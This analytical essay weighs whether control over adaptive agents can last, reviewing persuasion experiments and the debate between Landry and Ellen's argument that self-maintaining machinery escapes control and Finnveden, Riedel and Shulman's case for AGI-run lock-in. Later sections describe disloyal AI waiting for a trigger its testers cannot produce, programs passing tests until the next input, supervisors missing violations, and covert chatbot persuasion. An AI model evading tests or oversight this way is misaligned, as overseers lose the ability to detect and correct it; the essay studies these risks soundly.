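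A 21-point shift is a net change, so it doesn't show how many people the chatbot could control. Out of 100 people, it might have won over 21 and left the rest unmoved, or won over 40 and driven 19 away. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the average alone, because they never see how the same person would have answered without the conversation. Even if they knew that 21 people had changed sides, they couldn't conclude that the chatbot could have changed those people's minds about a different policy, or changed them back the next day.

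The 70 percent in the experiment with the two squares is ambiguous too. Every participant might have chosen the target 70 times in 100. Or the program might have steered 40 percent of the participants to the target every time and had no effect on the rest, who chose it half the time. The average would be the same, but the program would have reliably controlled participants only in the second case.

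The weak covert effect is an average, so it could also hide large effects on individuals. If a message moves half its audience 20 points one way and the other half 20 points the other way, the average shift is zero. A controller that could tell the two halves apart in advance could steer people by sending the message only to those it would move in the intended direction.

Some goals depend only on the average effect. A campaign that needs 1 percent more votes can get them from anyone. But controlling a particular person requires succeeding with that person, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that even the best persuaders are far from succeeding every time. Among people who initially opposed a statement, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI. The other 52 percent did not, and some of the 48 percent might have changed their minds anyway.

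### When people know about the prediction or the steering

People who hear a prediction of their behavior can try to defeat it, but knowing that someone is predicting or steering them doesn't always change what they do. They also need a reason to resist and a way to do it.

In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people who had the open conversation rated the chatbot as far more biased and intent on persuading them than people who talked with it about autumn. Their opinions still shifted by 21 points. They recognized the persuasion but had no particular reason to resist a good argument. People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to notice persuasion, and were less willing to keep using the chatbot. A company that steers its users may therefore lose some of them even if they never work out what it wants them to believe.

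Schultze-Kraft, Jonany and colleagues (2021), in *Suppress Me if You Can*, showed people the size of their own readiness potential after each movement and asked them to make it as small as possible. The researchers found no evidence that people could suppress it and still move voluntarily. Knowing about the signal and trying to hide it did not appear to help them do so.

In the game with two squares, people could have resisted the program but had no reason to try. A participant who tossed a coin before every choice would pick the target half the time whatever the program did, and would win 25 rewards on average, the same as someone who always chose the target. Results from people who don't know about the program therefore can't show how well it would steer people who do. Forecasts from phone records have the same limitation, because the users had no reason to avoid their usual places.

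### A direct test of control over one person

The most direct test would give a controller a new target for the same person in every round. Researchers could adapt Dezfouli and colleagues' game by having a computer pick left or right at random before each round and tell only the controller. The controller could change the prizes within a fixed budget and send messages, but couldn't block either choice. The researchers would report how often each participant chose the target, instead of a group average.

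Choosing targets at random would prevent a participant's habits from making the controller look successful. Someone who always goes left would reach the target in half the rounds without a controller, so only a higher rate would be evidence of control. The controller would also have to get the same person to go left in some rounds and right in others, which is closer to Dennett's definition of control than steadily pushing them towards one side.

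After a few hundred rounds, the researchers would tell the participant about the controller, pay them a bonus each time it missed its target, and give them a coin to toss. They could gradually raise the bonus and record how much the controller had to spend to maintain its success rate. Comparing the rounds before and after would show how much of the control depended on the participant not knowing about the controller, and how much on their having nothing to gain by resisting.

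A single miss would show that a controller didn't have perfect control of a particular person, but no number of successes would prove that it did. After 300 rounds without a miss, the controller could still have a failure rate of up to about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

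## Whether control over adaptive agents could last indefinitely

A controller that fails in one round out of 1,000 on average has a 74 percent chance of getting through 300 rounds without failing. Its chance falls to about 37 percent over 1,000 rounds and about 1 in 22,000 over 10,000 rounds. If each round is a year, the controller could look perfect for a lifetime but would still probably fail within a thousand years.

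### How small risks add up

A constant risk of losing control, however small, makes failure certain in the long run. Control can last forever only if the risk keeps falling fast enough. Suppose the risk is 1 percent in the first century and halves each following century. The chance of keeping control throughout is 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9975 and so on, which never drops below about 98 percent.

A slower fall isn't always enough. If the risk is 1 percent in the first century, half of 1 percent in the second, a third of 1 percent in the third and so on, the sum of the risks is infinite and control eventually fails. The same happens if the risk halves at first but then stops falling.

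| Risk of losing control | Still in control after 1,000 years | After a million years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | 37% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1% in the first century, then halving each century | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 1% in the first century, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 97% | 91% | 0 |
| Halving from 1%, but never below 0.01% a century | 98% | 36% | 0 |

The third row shows that control can be certain to fail eventually and still be likely to last a million years, so anyone who argues that control must fail also has to say how soon.

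### The case that control must fail

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, argues that nobody could keep control of machines that learn and maintain themselves. Remmelt Ellen, who has worked with Landry, explains the argument in *The Control Problem* (Ellen, 2023). Ellen uses Brcic and Yampolskiy's definition of control, but defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) unusually, as "self-sufficient learning machinery", meaning connected artificial parts that learn, and that maintain and replace themselves without human help. A fully automated economy would count. Ellen calls the machinery safe if conditions on Earth stay within the range that people need to survive.

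Ellen divides control into five steps, each of which can go wrong. The controller has to detect what is happening, model it, simulate the effects, compare them with its goals and correct them. If each step independently handled 99 percent of the effects that matter, all five together would handle only about 95 percent.

These gaps support two conclusions. Ellen calls the first "uncontainability", meaning that nobody can guarantee that the risk of human extinction stays below an acceptable limit. The second is "convergence", meaning that the risk rises towards certainty. Uncontainability alone wouldn't show that control will fail, because a system can stay safe even if nobody can guarantee it.

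The case for convergence depends on natural selection. Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, sets it out in nine steps, which come down to these:

1. No system can sense, model and correct all its effects on its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will therefore change in ways it didn't foresee.
3. Some of these changes make parts of the machinery better at maintaining or copying themselves, so those parts become more common.
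4. Preserving the machinery's original goals against this selection takes more control than any system can have.
5. Machines need conditions that living things can't survive, and machines have a competitive advantage.
6. The machinery therefore ends up destroying all biological life, whatever goals its builders gave it.

Ellen illustrates the fifth step with computer chips. Making chips requires melting silicon at more than 1,400°C, and chips run best when very cold, while people need temperatures near room temperature. One critic replied to Ellen that machines could use the rest of the solar system or live in symbiosis with biological life. These possibilities make extinction less certain, but they don't show that people would still be in control.

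Ellen expects all this to take decades to centuries, and reports Landry's estimate that self-sufficient machinery would cause extinction across the ecosystem in less than 500 years. In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen defines the long term for the field as more than a thousand years in practice. Landry's estimate matters because without a timescale, one can't use the argument to distinguish the first row of the table from the third.

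### Whether errors have to accumulate

Ellen and several readers of Petillo's essay agree that the fourth step is the crux of the argument. Petillo doesn't try to prove that step and claims only that the argument as a whole is plausible.

In a discussion of Petillo's essay, one reader objected that small errors don't have to grow into large ones. The reader argued that engineers keep failure rates very low in complicated systems by using backups and safety margins, and that a more intelligent controller should be better at this. Ellen replied that backups work well in aircraft because their software isn't constantly changing. Another defender of the argument pointed out that a Boeing aircraft lost a door in flight even though two earlier crashes had led to tighter controls. The incident shows that checks can overlook a cause of failure, but not that such oversights must pile up until the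 whole system fails.

Ellen has a better argument for why they might. Error correction removes the faults it can detect, which leaves more room for those it can't. Suppose 1,000 harmful variants of a program appear, a checker removes 99 percent of them, and the survivors double between checks. If the checker misses variants at random, the 10 survivors become 20, the next check leaves 0.2 on average, and the variants soon die out. But if the 10 survived because the checker can't detect them, the next check won't remove them either, and after seven doublings there will be 1,280.

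A 99 percent success rate can therefore lead to either outcome. Whether errors accumulate depends on whether a fault that escapes one check is more likely to escape the next, and on whether anyone can improve the checker before the fault has spread. Landry and Ellen would need to show that some harmful variants will always escape repeated checks, and that no controller can improve its checks in time to stop them.

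Ellen's group said in 2023 that nobody had yet turned the argument for uncontainability into a mathematical theorem with empirically sound premises. The group was working with Anders Sandberg on a simplified model that might lead to one. No such theorem seems to exist yet. The closest result is Gumbau Mezquita's proof that no algorithm can certify in general that a self-modifying system will remain safe. This supports part of the argument for uncontainability, but Gumbau Mezquita explicitly denies that the proof shows such systems are unsafe.

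### The case that control could last for millions of years

Other researchers think advanced AI could make control far more durable than it has ever been. This idea was one of the weakest parts of Holden Karnofsky's case for the importance of the present century when he wrote *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021). He could support it only with informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later wrote an in-depth technical report on it with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman.

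*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. The claim is about what is possible, not what is likely, and it assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself.

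The institution would first have to preserve its goal. People could store the goal as an artificial mind that can judge new situations, and keep many copies of it. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1 percent chance of damage before the next repair, and the repair restores the value held by most copies. The chance of restoring the wrong value is about 0.03 percent with three copies, 0.001 percent with five, and 1 in 2 billion with eleven. Modest amounts of extra hardware could therefore make the risk fall as fast as in the second row of the table.

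This calculation assumes that damage to one copy doesn't make damage to the others more likely. A meteor that hits a computer can destroy every copy inside it, so Finnveden and colleagues would spread the copies across the Earth and eventually into space. They cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse. That is the minimum risk in the table's last row, and it would leave only about a 36 percent chance of lasting a million years. But an AI civilisation could survive many disasters that would kill people. For example, it could use nuclear power if dust from a volcano or an asteroid blocked the sun for years.

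Next, the institution would have to keep its AI systems loyal. Copying a system's data exactly can't guarantee this, because the system may still change its values as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest frequently resetting systems to a version the institution has already tested. Less experienced copies could supervise those that have learned more, and several copies could vote on important decisions.

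Finally, the institution would have to defeat its opponents. Past regimes fell to invasion, as Nazi Germany did after 12 years, lost their leaders or faced revolt by their own soldiers. A world government with loyal AI soldiers and officials would have no foreign rivals and wouldn't depend on human supporters. It could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, computing hardware roughly as powerful as a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall.

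They name three things that could still end the institution's control: an alien civilisation, the exhaustion of usable resources, and a physical event that disrupts the whole universe. They are less sure about loyalty than about copying or defence, and accept that they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. They expect disloyal AI to end up ruling the world if people can't make AI systems loyal in the first place.

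### Opponents who keep learning

Landry and Ellen think some risk will always remain, while Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could reduce it to nearly zero. Keeping risk that low is harder with adaptive agents than when protecting data from random damage, because the agents can look for new weaknesses.

Suppose a controller starts with 100 weaknesses, and each has a 0.01 percent chance per century of ending its control. The total risk is then about 1 percent per century. If the controller fixes half of its weaknesses each century and no new ones appear, the risk also halves each century, and control may last forever. But if the agents find five new weaknesses each century, the number levels off at about 10, and the risk at about 0.1 percent per century. The chance of control lasting a million years is then less than 1 in 20,000.

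Fixing weaknesses faster isn't enough for the controller if agents keep finding new ones at a steady rate. Even if it fixed 90 percent each century, between five and six weaknesses would remain. The controller would have to make discoveries rarer over time or make each one less dangerous. Finnveden and colleagues propose doing both by preventing opponents from building powerful weapons, founding a rival power or escaping into space. A person who finds a flaw in the controller's software can do little with it if loyal machines control every factory and weapon.

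If all the loyal machines in their plan run similar software, one flaw could affect all of them at once, however many copies there are. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control the institution would need, because a hack might do more damage where power is centralised. Using different software in different places would help, but the systems might then interpret the institution's goal differently.

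### Who controls the controllers

Every system that supervises others could itself go wrong. Gumbau Mezquita considers a tower of AI systems, each supervising the one below. If a supervisor is much weaker than the system it watches, it will miss some violations. If it is equally capable and can modify itself, no algorithm can certify in general that it will remain a good supervisor. Adding another supervisor moves the problem up a level, so the highest one is always uncertified.

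The theorem assumes that every supervisor modifies itself. The institution Finnveden and colleagues describe could avoid this by resetting its supervisors to a fixed version. But a supervisor that never learns may fall behind the agents it watches.

Testing has a similar problem. Gumbau Mezquita describes a program that changes as the tests expand, so that it passes every test so far but always fails on the next input. Finnveden and colleagues also accept that a disloyal AI could wait for a signal that its testers can't produce, such as the factors of a huge number. They suggest supervising the AI closely whenever it receives an input that nobody could have tested, and inspecting its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. Both precautions depend on supervisors that can recognise disloyalty.

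Even if an institution's machines are perfectly loyal, people may not control the institution. Chin and colleagues hold that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. For individuals, organised groups and humanity as a whole, they ask whether people can still set and change their goals. A government could therefore pursue its founders' goals flawlessly for a million years while humanity had no control over it. The founders would also lose control if they changed their minds and the machines kept pursuing the original goals.

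Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every change except those made by an approved method, such as a democratic vote. Humanity could then keep control of its goals while machines carried them out. This would also reduce the domination that Pettit objects to, provided the machines couldn't ignore or manipulate the vote.

Chin and colleagues argue that humanity can also lose control without any machine gaining it. AI might disrupt something people depend on, such as the food supply, or people might lose the skills they need to step in. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials in which people practised fractions with an AI assistant, then lost access to it without warning. Those people solved 57 percent of the test problems, compared with 73 percent for people who never had the assistant. The trials are weak evidence of what would happen over centuries, but they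 suggest that a right to take back control could become useless if nobody practised using it.

### Whether lasting control would require stopping adaptation

Preventing an agent from learning is the surest way to keep it from discovering how to escape. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about an institution that lasts millions of years on Earth, because it could give up economic growth and new technology. It could also ban philosophical investigations that might change its values.

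Complete stagnation would eventually be fatal. The sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years, and an institution that had stopped developing technology too early might be unable to leave. Over shorter periods, it might be unable to respond to a disaster its founders hadn't foreseen.

An institution might also remove the adaptive agents it wanted to control. Finnveden and colleagues note that it could in principle replace all humans with loyal machines, though they think stability would not require anything so extreme. Replacing people would secure the institution's goal, but the institution would no longer be controlling them.

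Control that lasts without stopping adaptation would have to leave most behaviour alone. The institution could let people change their jobs, beliefs and customs while preventing them from building certain weapons. Similarly, locking the right-hand door only after the player has gone right twice works whatever the player has learned. A real institution would find control harder to maintain, because people could discover a new kind of weapon that its rules didn't cover.

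The two sides are therefore partly discussing different systems. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to Landry's argument, applies the argument only to machine ecosystems that are fully self-sufficient and persist over time. Ellen's definition adds that such machinery keeps learning. The institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe could freeze or reset much of what Ellen assumes will keep changing. But it would still need mines, factories and power stations, whose machines would wear out and need replacing. If Landry is right, this physical upkeep could introduce unplanned changes even while every stored copy of the goal remained perfect.

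### Evidence that would favour either side

A theorem would help Landry and Ellen most if it showed that some minimum risk remains however much checking a controller does, and estimated that minimum. Proving only that the risk never reaches zero wouldn't be enough, because a risk that halves every century also never reaches zero.

Researchers could test the mechanism on a small scale by running isolated populations of programs that copy and modify themselves, and using checkers to remove any that depart from a set goal. They could then add more checkers and see whether the failure rate keeps falling or levels off. Levelling off would favour Landry and Ellen's view, especially if every checker had missed the remaining faults. A steady fall over many generations would favour the view of Finnveden and colleagues, provided it continued when some programs gained by escaping and the researchers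 kept changing the conditions.

Researchers could also measure how often different copies of an AI make the same mistake. Suppose each of eleven copies gives a disloyal answer 1 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will almost never give a disloyal answer at the same time. But if they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be disloyal 1 percent of the time, so the other ten copies add no protection.

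Direct observation can't settle a claim about millions of years. If 1,000 separate systems ran for ten years without a failure, each system's yearly risk of failure could still be as high as about 0.03 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a system would have only about a 74 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. Showing that the risk was below one in a million per year would take about three million system-years without a failure. Those systems would all have run in the same decade or so, so their record wouldn't show how they would cope with later technologies and opponents.
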